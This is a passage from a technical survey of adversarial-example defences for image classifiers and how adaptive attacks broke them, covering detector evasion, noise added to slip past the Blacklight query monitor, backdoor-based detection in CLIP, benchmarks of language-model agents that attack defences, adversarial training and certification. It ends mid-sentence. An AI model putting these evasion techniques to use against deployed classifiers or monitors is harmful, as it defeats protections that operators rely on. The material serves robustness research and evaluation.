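#### Randomised labels

Random answers can make a binary search fail. If the service running the two-input classifier wrongly returns A at the midpoint (0.25, 0.7), the attacker searches the wrong half of the line and ends up near that midpoint, almost twice as far from the original as the true crossing. When 5% of answers are wrong, a ten-query search has a 40% chance of at least one error.

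In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced 5% of an MNIST classifier's labels with random wrong ones. The median distance to the boundary point each attack found became 34 times larger for the Boundary Attack and 3.5 times larger for HopSkipJump. Querying each point three times and taking the majority label largely restored HopSkipJump's performance, but not the Boundary Attack's. A single wrong label can make the Boundary Attack accept a point on the wrong side of the boundary, and it has no step for getting back across.

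PopSkipJump adapts HopSkipJump to random labels. It estimates how the probability of each label changes along the search line, then calculates how many queries it needs to estimate a direction as accurately as HopSkipJump does without noise. With 5% of labels replaced, its median distance grew by 5% and it used 25% more queries than without noise. If each answer is wrong with probability q, the method's formula implies that the queries needed for each direction grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)². This is a factor of 1.2 for q = 5% and 25 for q = 40%, but noise at the 40% level would also give legitimate users very poor answers.

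A defender can do better by adding noise to the input, which makes the label random mainly near the boundary, where the attacker needs reliable labels but most customers do not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested input noise, dropout, and random cropping and resizing. Against each defence, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as on the undefended network, but under heavy noise it could need a million queries. The 2017 claim about randomness therefore fails for the Boundary Attack and holds for an adapted attack only if the attacker can make enough queries.

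#### Limits on queries

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attack that needs 1.2 million queries takes about 11 hours, one that needs 20,000 takes 11 minutes, and one that needs 39 takes just over a second. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, they cost $1,800, $30 and 6 cents. The three attacks aim for changes of different sizes, but a limit that would have stopped the 1.2-million-query attack has no effect on the 39-query one.

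Monitoring for near-duplicate queries is a better defence, but it can also be evaded. Blacklight, which compares fingerprints of incoming images, detected plain DPAttack on 76.5% of images. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the queries, Blacklight detected the attack on none of the images, and the attack succeeded on 43% of them within 100 queries. They did not report results for the noisy version in longer attacks, which give the monitor more queries to compare.

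As another defence, Chen and colleagues suggest answering "unknown" when the model is not confident. Suppose the two-input classifier does this whenever the probability of class A is between 0.4 and 0.6, so z is between −0.405 and 0.405. The adversarial example at (0.3, 0.6), where z is −0.3, then gets the answer "unknown", and no change within a budget of 0.2 produces the label B. The drawback is that the service also refuses to answer some honest customers. With a larger budget, the attacker can still follow the new boundary between "unknown" and B. The defence also depends on the model's confidence being meaningful. On the masked twin, the same rule covers only values of z between −0.004 and 0.004, so (0.3, 0.6) still gets the label B.

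## Why defences fail against attacks designed for them

Masked gradients, misleading scores and diverse ensembles are very different defences, but all three did well in their designers' tests and much worse against attacks designed for them. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial vision-language models in 2026, describe a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them.

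Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack must come after the defenders have fully specified their defence. Only the threat model restricts the attack, by defining the attacker's access and perturbation budget.

### The argument, premise by premise

Most of the failures fit one argument:

1. The designers test the defence on known attacks.
2. The defence removes something those attacks rely on, such as a usable gradient.
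3. The decision boundary stays close to ordinary images.
4. So an attack that relies on something else will succeed.

Almost every evaluation tests a defence only against existing attacks, because nobody can run an attack that doesn't exist yet. It is easy to build a defence that passes such a test without being robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors, states an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. For example, masking a model's gradients can stop the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) without making the model robust.

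A sound defence makes premise 3 false. It moves the decision boundary far enough away that no permitted change produces a wrong label, at least for most images. Such a defence may still satisfy premises 1 and 2, so evaluators cannot tell it from an unsound one by its results on known attacks.

The conclusion is a prediction rather than a theorem, since an adversarial example can exist but be too hard to find in practice. It is also slightly too narrow, because attackers often succeed by making better use of the same information. For example, PGD broke the diverse ensemble by taking more and larger steps.

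#### A defence that leaves the boundary where it was

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a defence for which premise 3 holds by design. The "anti-adversary" changes an image to make the network more confident in the label it has already given, so the label stays the same, apart from rare numerical errors. On the two-input classifier z = 3a − 2b, with a change of 0.1 to each input, the defence moves (0.5, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.3) and raises the probability of class A from 0.67 to 0.77. But it also moves the adversarial example (0.3, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.7), which raises the probability of the wrong class, B, from 0.57 to 0.69.

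The designers added the anti-adversary defence to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and reported 79.2% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, which uses only predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. They also used APGD to build adversarial examples on the network without the anti-adversary, and these lowered the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%. The defence had flattened the loss, which hindered attacks that use gradients or scores, but it had not made the network more robust.

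The designers had also tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% accuracy with and without the defence. That was close to the 88.0% on clean images, so the attacks had hardly worked. Croce and colleagues suspect that the designers used them incorrectly or stopped them too early.

### One success and any number of failures

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because it tests very few of the permitted changes. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 different levels, which allows about 10^3,780 altered images. An attack that runs for 1,000 steps tests about 1,000 of them. If the model mislabels any of these, it isn't robust at the original image, and anyone can confirm this by measuring the change and running the model. When the attack fails, almost all the altered images remain unchecked, and further failed attacks barely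 reduce their number, so only a mathematical proof can cover them all.

A published accuracy figure covers many images, so refuting it takes more than one adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting the most successful attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each fool 30 out of 100 images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, so averaging the results also gives 70%, but only 40% of the images withstand both attacks.

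Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on unseen data. If designers change their defence in response to an attack, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence is robust, especially when skilled people have tried hard to make them work. But the strength of that evidence depends on how well the attacks suited the defence, and published evaluations have often used poorly suited attacks.

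### Ten detectors

A defender can try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew the method but not the trained detector or its exact training data, and one who knew everything about the detector.

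Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector had caught 99% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

To fool a classifier and a separate detector at the same time, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one network with an extra class for "adversarial":

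Gᵢ(x) = Zᵢ(x) for each ordinary class i,  G_extra(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x).

Here Zᵢ is the classifier's logit for class i, and D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the input. If the highest class logit is 4, the extra class has a logit of 6 when D is 0.5, so G picks it, but only 2 when D is −0.5, so G picks a real class. An ordinary targeted attack that makes G pick one of the real classes therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector. Against one MNIST detector the attack always succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

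Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One flagged images with unusual activity in components that natural MNIST digits hardly use. Those components mostly describe the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST but which typical attacks brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, this difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

The most successful of the ten detectors, and the only one Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken", used dropout. It ran the network 30 times with different random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the outputs varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's usual combined attack. They then summed the logit losses of several networks, each with a fixed choice of switched-off parts, and looked for one image that fooled them all. This succeeded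 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average change to the image was about five times larger than without the detector, but still invisible to people.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and lowered the accuracy of every one. For each, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, and tried the simplest attack that would test the guess. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

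One defence, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to how the output changes nearby. Averaging gradients over nearby points gets around this, as the rippled classifier from the discussion of single-step training shows. Its slope for a at the starting point is −2, which has the wrong sign, but its average slope over random nearby points with a standard deviation of 0.03 is about 2.9, close to the plain classifier's 3. The attack on k-winners-take-all averaged gradients at 20,000 nearby points for each step. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 13.1% that the designers had reported to 0% for an ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adding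 the defence had therefore removed the protection that adversarial training gives by itself.

Another defence adds noise to an image and flags it if the logits shift in an unusual way. PGD examples fail this test because the network is too confident in them, and minimal changes fail because they end so close to the boundary that noise flips the label. The adaptive attack avoided both problems by copying an ordinary image. It took a real image x_t from another class and changed the input until its logits were similar, by minimising

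‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack reduced the rate to 17%, and to 0% when the attack also averaged over the noise.

Even a careful adaptive attack can optimise slightly the wrong objective. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the predicted class's detector scored it highly enough. Its designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier predicted "cat" while the attack was raising the truck detector's score, the higher truck score did not help the image get accepted. Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors instead chose a class in advance, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. Trying every class in turn cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They call a loss "consistent" if a higher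 value always means a stronger attack, and found that several of the original evaluations did not use a consistent loss.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns against copying its attacks as templates, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences it examined. Several of the original evaluations had gone wrong by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

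### Nine defences that adapt at test time

Croce and colleagues studied defences that do extra optimisation each time they classify an image. Some adjust the image before classifying it, as a purifier does, and others adjust the network's weights or internal values. For each defence, the table gives the original result on CIFAR-10, the main result from their re-evaluation, and the accuracy of the same underlying network without the defence. The re-evaluated figures for the anti-adversary defence are from the RayS attack. The budget is 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

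| Defence | Originally reported | Re-measured | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Correcting internal values (budget 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raising the loss for all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
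| One-step learned purification | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purification guided by a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversing attacks using image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the nine defences weakened a network that was already robust. The generative purifier gave the largest real improvement, but ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 40% robust accuracy without the extra running time.

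The best attack differed from one defence to the next, but each was built from known techniques. For the self-supervised purifier, Croce and colleagues modified BPDA to average the gradients at every intermediate image, rather than take the gradient only at the final purified image. This pushed the whole purification process towards a wrong label. In the purifier's original paper, FGSM had often done more damage than PGD, which was a warning sign.

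### What AutoAttack can and cannot test

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, gave researchers a common minimum standard for testing defences. It runs two forms of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted version of the DLR loss. It also runs FAB, a gradient-based search for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which needs only scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. Users don't have to tune any settings, which removes one common cause of weak attack results.

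AutoAttack is a fixed program, so the no-free-lunch argument applies to it. Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors compared results on four defences that Croce and Hein had also tested. On two of them, the custom attacks succeeded completely and AutoAttack only partly. AutoAttack also cannot be used directly on a defence that rejects suspicious images. RobustBench, a public ranking that relies on standard attacks, excludes models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that optimise during classification.

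AutoAttack can make a weak defence look strong when its images are generated on one network and tested on another. By default, it returns the original image when an attack fails or when the model already misclassifies the image. Several designers of test-time defences ran AutoAttack on the underlying network, then tested the defended network on the images it returned. The underlying networks were fairly robust, so most of those images were unaltered. Using this method, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for the differential-equation defence. When they also kept the altered images from unsuccessful APGD runs, accuracy was 52.2%.

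APGD can also fail when masking is severe. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for paper ballots, tested a small network with a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the whole image and should therefore reduce accuracy to zero. None of the iterated attacks, including APGD, did so consistently with cross-entropy loss, and a momentum attack left one version of the network at 16% accuracy.

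### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to avoid these problems. It needed no adversarial training, and they reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five percentage points above the best earlier model's.

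#### How it works

The defence first makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32×32 down to 4×4, and adds random noise, shifts and colour changes. The network processes all the copies together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

They also noticed that an attack which makes a network call a dog a car often leaves its middle layers still responding to a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax:

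1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, output the k-th highest value across the layers.

Suppose an attack has fooled only the first of three layers, and the layers give "cat" and "dog" the logits (0, 10), (3, 1) and (2, 1). A plain average gives 1.7 for cat and 4 for dog, so the fooled layer decides the result. Step 1 subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives (−10, 0), (0, −2) and (0, −1). Step 2 subtracts the highest value for each class, which is already 0, so nothing changes. With k = 2, we take the second-highest value for each class, which is 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is cat.

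CrossMax also hinders gradient-based attacks. In the example, the dog score comes entirely from the third layer. A small change that makes the second layer more favourable to "dog" doesn't affect the output, so the gradient doesn't reflect it, even though the change would help the attack later. The layer that determines the score can also change at every step.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave another reason for confidence. When they optimised an image so that the model would assign it to a chosen class, people could recognise the result. Adversarially trained networks also have this property, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan took it as a sign that the gradients were useful. They hypothesised that a model will also be robust if its adversarial changes look meaningful to people.

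#### How the re-evaluation went

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained their own models with the defence's published code. The larger models behind the highest reported figures were not public. Under AutoAttack, the retrained models had an accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, similar to the results in the code's repository.

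One existing check for masked gradients is to plot the loss around an image. Here the plot showed tall spikes in every direction, but fixing the random choices made it much smoother, so most of the spikes came from randomness. A second check tests the attack rather than the model. The evaluator retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. A good attack should find one every time, but this one found an adversarial example only 60% of the time.

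The new attack combined familiar techniques. Each row below the AutoAttack result adds to the attack in the row above it, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Building the examples on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
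| Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a loss based on logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax helped the attacker most on CIFAR-10. The attacker left this rule out while building the examples, then submitted them to the full defence. A separate attack based on APGD reduced accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. Using the better of the two attacks for each image reduced it to 10.9% and 13.6%.

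An earlier version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack. An adversarial example refutes a defence only if it stays within the allowed limits, and this is easy to check once the images are available.

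"Ensemble everything everywhere" also weakens an argument that seemed reasonable in 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors thought their attack on one partly robust defence was close to the strongest possible, partly because the optimised images were recognisable. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also produces recognisable optimised images, but it has very little robustness.

### A CLIP defence that its designers attacked themselves

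CLIP can classify images without special training by comparing an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a test-time defence for it. The defender plants a backdoor, a hidden response that is normally planted by an attacker. To do this, the defender edits a layer to produce a strong signal when its activations show the average shift that attacks cause. If the signal passes a threshold, the defence changes the image by up to 4/255 to undo the attack. It takes two steps away from the image's current features, then one step towards those of clean images.

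On ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255, ordinary PGD reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% without the defence and 39.6% with it. Wang and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that maximises

cross-entropy − β · max(p − τ, 0),

where p is the signal, τ is the threshold, and β sets how hard the attack tries to stay undetected. With β = 0.01, accuracy was 34.0%. With β = 0.1 it was 27.2%, and with β = 1 it rose to 34.7%, presumably because the attack was spending too much effort on hiding. Undefended CLIP had 0.3% accuracy at β = 0.1, so the defence still seems to help.

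The designers deserve credit for publishing this test, but 27.2% is probably well above the true robust accuracy. The cross-entropy term uses the model's output on the attacked image before the repair, so the attack is not optimised to survive the repair. Croce and colleagues had shown in 2022 how to approximate such steps with BPDA. The attack also ran for only ten steps and tried four values of β, none between 0.1 and 1. Keeping the best value of β for each image could lower the figure without any new technique.

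In the comparison with other defences, the anti-adversary averages 34.4% accuracy across 16 datasets under ordinary PGD, compared with 1.0% for undefended CLIP. A defence meant to leave every label unchanged should not produce such a gain, which is a reason to be cautious about the other scores in that test too.

### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly, but they had fixed programs such as AutoAttack in mind. An AI agent that reads the defence's code before writing an attack works more like a human researcher. The no-free-lunch argument does not rule out such an agent, because the agent chooses its attack after seeing the defence.

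*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can break defences against adversarial attacks. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers searched about 612,000 preprints for defences with public code and managed to run 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published methods to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

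In the published results, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences but only 37% of the real-world ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. The two models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defences in real research code.

In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run 31 of the 51 real defences as a plain function from image to scores. It got gradients for 22, a working single-step attack for 13 and a working iterated attack for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. Many of the failures therefore came from trouble with old or messy code and are little evidence of the defences' strength.

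These scores are from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current models would probably break many more defences. The success criterion is lenient, since a model that falls from 90% to 44% counts as broken even if it retains some protection. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so designers could run such an agent before publishing, although a failed attempt would be only weak evidence of robustness.

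### How realistic are these attackers?

An adaptive white-box test gives the attacker the weights, the code and plenty of time. Real attackers usually have less, so a defence that fails the test might still work in practice, for example when a company keeps its model private. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers who lack white-box access.

However, several attacks succeeded with much less than full access. RayS used only the labels returned by the anti-adversary defence and had no information about the underlying network. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector that added an extra class by training their own copy on separate data. Examples made against the copy fooled the real detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than an undefended network required, so keeping the weights secret had added almost no protection. If a defence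 depends on some other secret, its designers should name it and test the defence against an attacker who knows everything else. PubDef's designers did this when they limited their claim to attackers who use public models.

Real attackers often choose simpler methods. The people who evaded the commercial phishing detector cropped, masked and blurred their images, without using gradients. For a company facing such attackers, a test with a budget of 8/255 may measure the wrong thing. This is a reason to add tests with crops and blurs, but it doesn't make a defence that fails on tiny changes secure, because an attacker who can change the image more freely has at least as many options. The use of simpler attacks matters more for deciding how to spend money, since resisting invisible changes may do less good than reviewing suspicious cases by hand.

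The strongest argument for many broken defences is that partial protection can be useful. The dropout detector forced attackers to make changes five times as large, and making attacks harder can be a sensible goal. Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors accept that some of the techniques they broke may, in another form, improve robustness, but they object to claims not backed by a strong adaptive test.

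Researchers can measure whether a defence gives partial protection by attacking the same network with and without it, using the best available attack on each. Many defences fail even this comparison. Four of the nine test-time defences lowered accuracy and made the network take between 2 and 407 times as long to run. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, had 32% accuracy when its designers combined it with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%. The attack used during training was probably too weak against the combined defence, so training left out the examples the network most needed to learn from.

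## Adversarial training and certified robustness

A defence that works regardless of what attackers know has to move the decision boundary away from ordinary images, so that fewer adversarial examples exist. Adversarial training does this by attacking the model throughout training. Certified defences go further by providing a proof that no permitted change to a particular image can alter its predicted label.

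### Training on the worst change found

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

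Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop estimates it with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Start from a random point within each image's budget and run several steps of PGD against the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the correct labels.
4. Update the weights, then attack the next batch from scratch.

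Suppose the two-input classifier z = 3a − 2b trains only on the input (0.5, 0.4), which has the label A, with a budget of 0.2. PGD moves the input to (0.3, 0.6), where z is −0.3. With a learning rate of 1, one update changes the weights to 3.17 and −1.66, and a second to 3.33 and −1.35. At (0.3, 0.6), z is now 0.19, so the classifier outputs A. The weights have the same signs as before, so this is still the worst permitted point, and no change within the budget can produce the label B.

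Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, because a robust decision boundary can be far more complicated. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. Under transfer-based attacks, the figures were above 95% and 64%.

### Why it survived the 2018 re-evaluation

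When Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences, PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. Its designers had claimed 46%, so the new attacks did not refute their claim. Athalye and colleagues argued that the method does not obfuscate gradients, because gradient-based attacks succeed on some images and the original evaluation had already checked for all five warning signs.

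A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can lower its loss by making its gradient misleading. This is harder when the training attack starts from a random point and recomputes the gradient many times, but it can still happen. An MNIST network trained this way against L-infinity attacks later turned out to mask its gradients under L2 attacks.

Stronger attacks have since reduced the 2017 CIFAR-10 result only slightly. RobustBench, the public ranking, now lists that network's robust accuracy as 44.04%.

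### Robust accuracy in 2026

The table combines RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking with results for other settings from its software documentation, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues). Both are from spring 2026.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | PGD adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
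| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | No defence (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the top models' results on the two datasets are not directly comparable. RobustBench also depends on researchers submitting their models, so it may leave out stronger ones.

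Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the CIFAR-10 model top-ranked for adversarial robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself, using more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks it first, so the record has stood for more than two years.

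Much of the progress since 2017 has come from extra data. According to RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy in 2020 without extra data and 65.87% with it. In 2023, the same architecture reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even near the top of the ranking. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top-ranked network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. APGD combined with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%.

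### What more data and compute could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E stays constant. Both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. For good images, extra compute is best used to increase N and D at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should allow roughly three times as many weights and images.

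The formula indicated that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they had trained on. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained with the same compute, scored 71.59%, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%.

The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly a billion times the leader's compute. That would take 25,000 top-end 2024 graphics processors about 3,000 years. The forecast extends far beyond the experiments, so 10³⁰ is only a rough guide, but scaling up the current method looks like a poor plan.

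#### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network got wrong. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed anything clear or now looked like another class. Excluding these raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

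Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the images were only those that fooled one network. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% robust accuracy is achievable at 8/255 on such small images. Invalid images do not explain most of the network's errors, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still valid.

#### Larger models without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But this figure is an average over random changes, masks and image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about robustness to gradient-based attacks.

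### The price in accuracy and the limits of the budget

Adversarial training can make a classifier mislabel examples it previously got right. Suppose an example of class B lies at (0.35, 0.55). The original two-input classifier labels it correctly, with z = −0.05, but the adversarially trained one gives z = 0.42 and labels it A. This point differs from the class A example at (0.5, 0.4) by 0.15 in each input, so no classifier can label both correctly and keep those labels when each input changes by up to 0.2.

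*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points. About half the matches used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 gap barely changes.

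The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's undefended network, but this does not show that it avoided the loss of accuracy. The undefended network is smaller and was trained without synthetic data, and the best ordinary models reach 99.5%.

Adversarial training also requires much more compute than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack uses nine times as much as an ordinary step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) likewise describes these repeated attacks as an obstacle to scaling up.

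Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points, so a good result under one norm may not carry over to another. Changes outside any norm budget can do more damage, and the smooth attack that defeated DiffPure also defeated an adversarially trained network.

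Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy under natural corruptions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 74.4% of heavily fogged images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, they report that adversarial training helps on average across many types of corruption on CIFAR-10.

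### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound by counting only images for which the defender can prove that the model predicts the correct label under every permitted change.

Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods work on larger networks, but may fail to certify an image that is safe.

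One conservative approach tracks the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. With a budget of 0.1 around (0.5, 0.4), a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible z is therefore 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, which proves that the label is A for every input within the budget.

With several layers, the ranges become too wide. Suppose one layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, and the next computes u − v. The true result is 2b, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. But u ranges from 0.7 to 1.1 and v from −0.1 to 0.3, so treating them separately gives a range of 0.4 to 1.2. This excess width can build up through a deep network until the bounds are too wide to prove robustness.

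Designers can train a network to keep these bounds narrow, but this greatly reduces its accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that, at 8/255, has a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, which is far more certainty than attacks alone can provide. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

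### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an ordinary base classifier f and certifies the new one's robustness without needing to know f's internal structure. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each input value, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common label.

Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an L2 norm below

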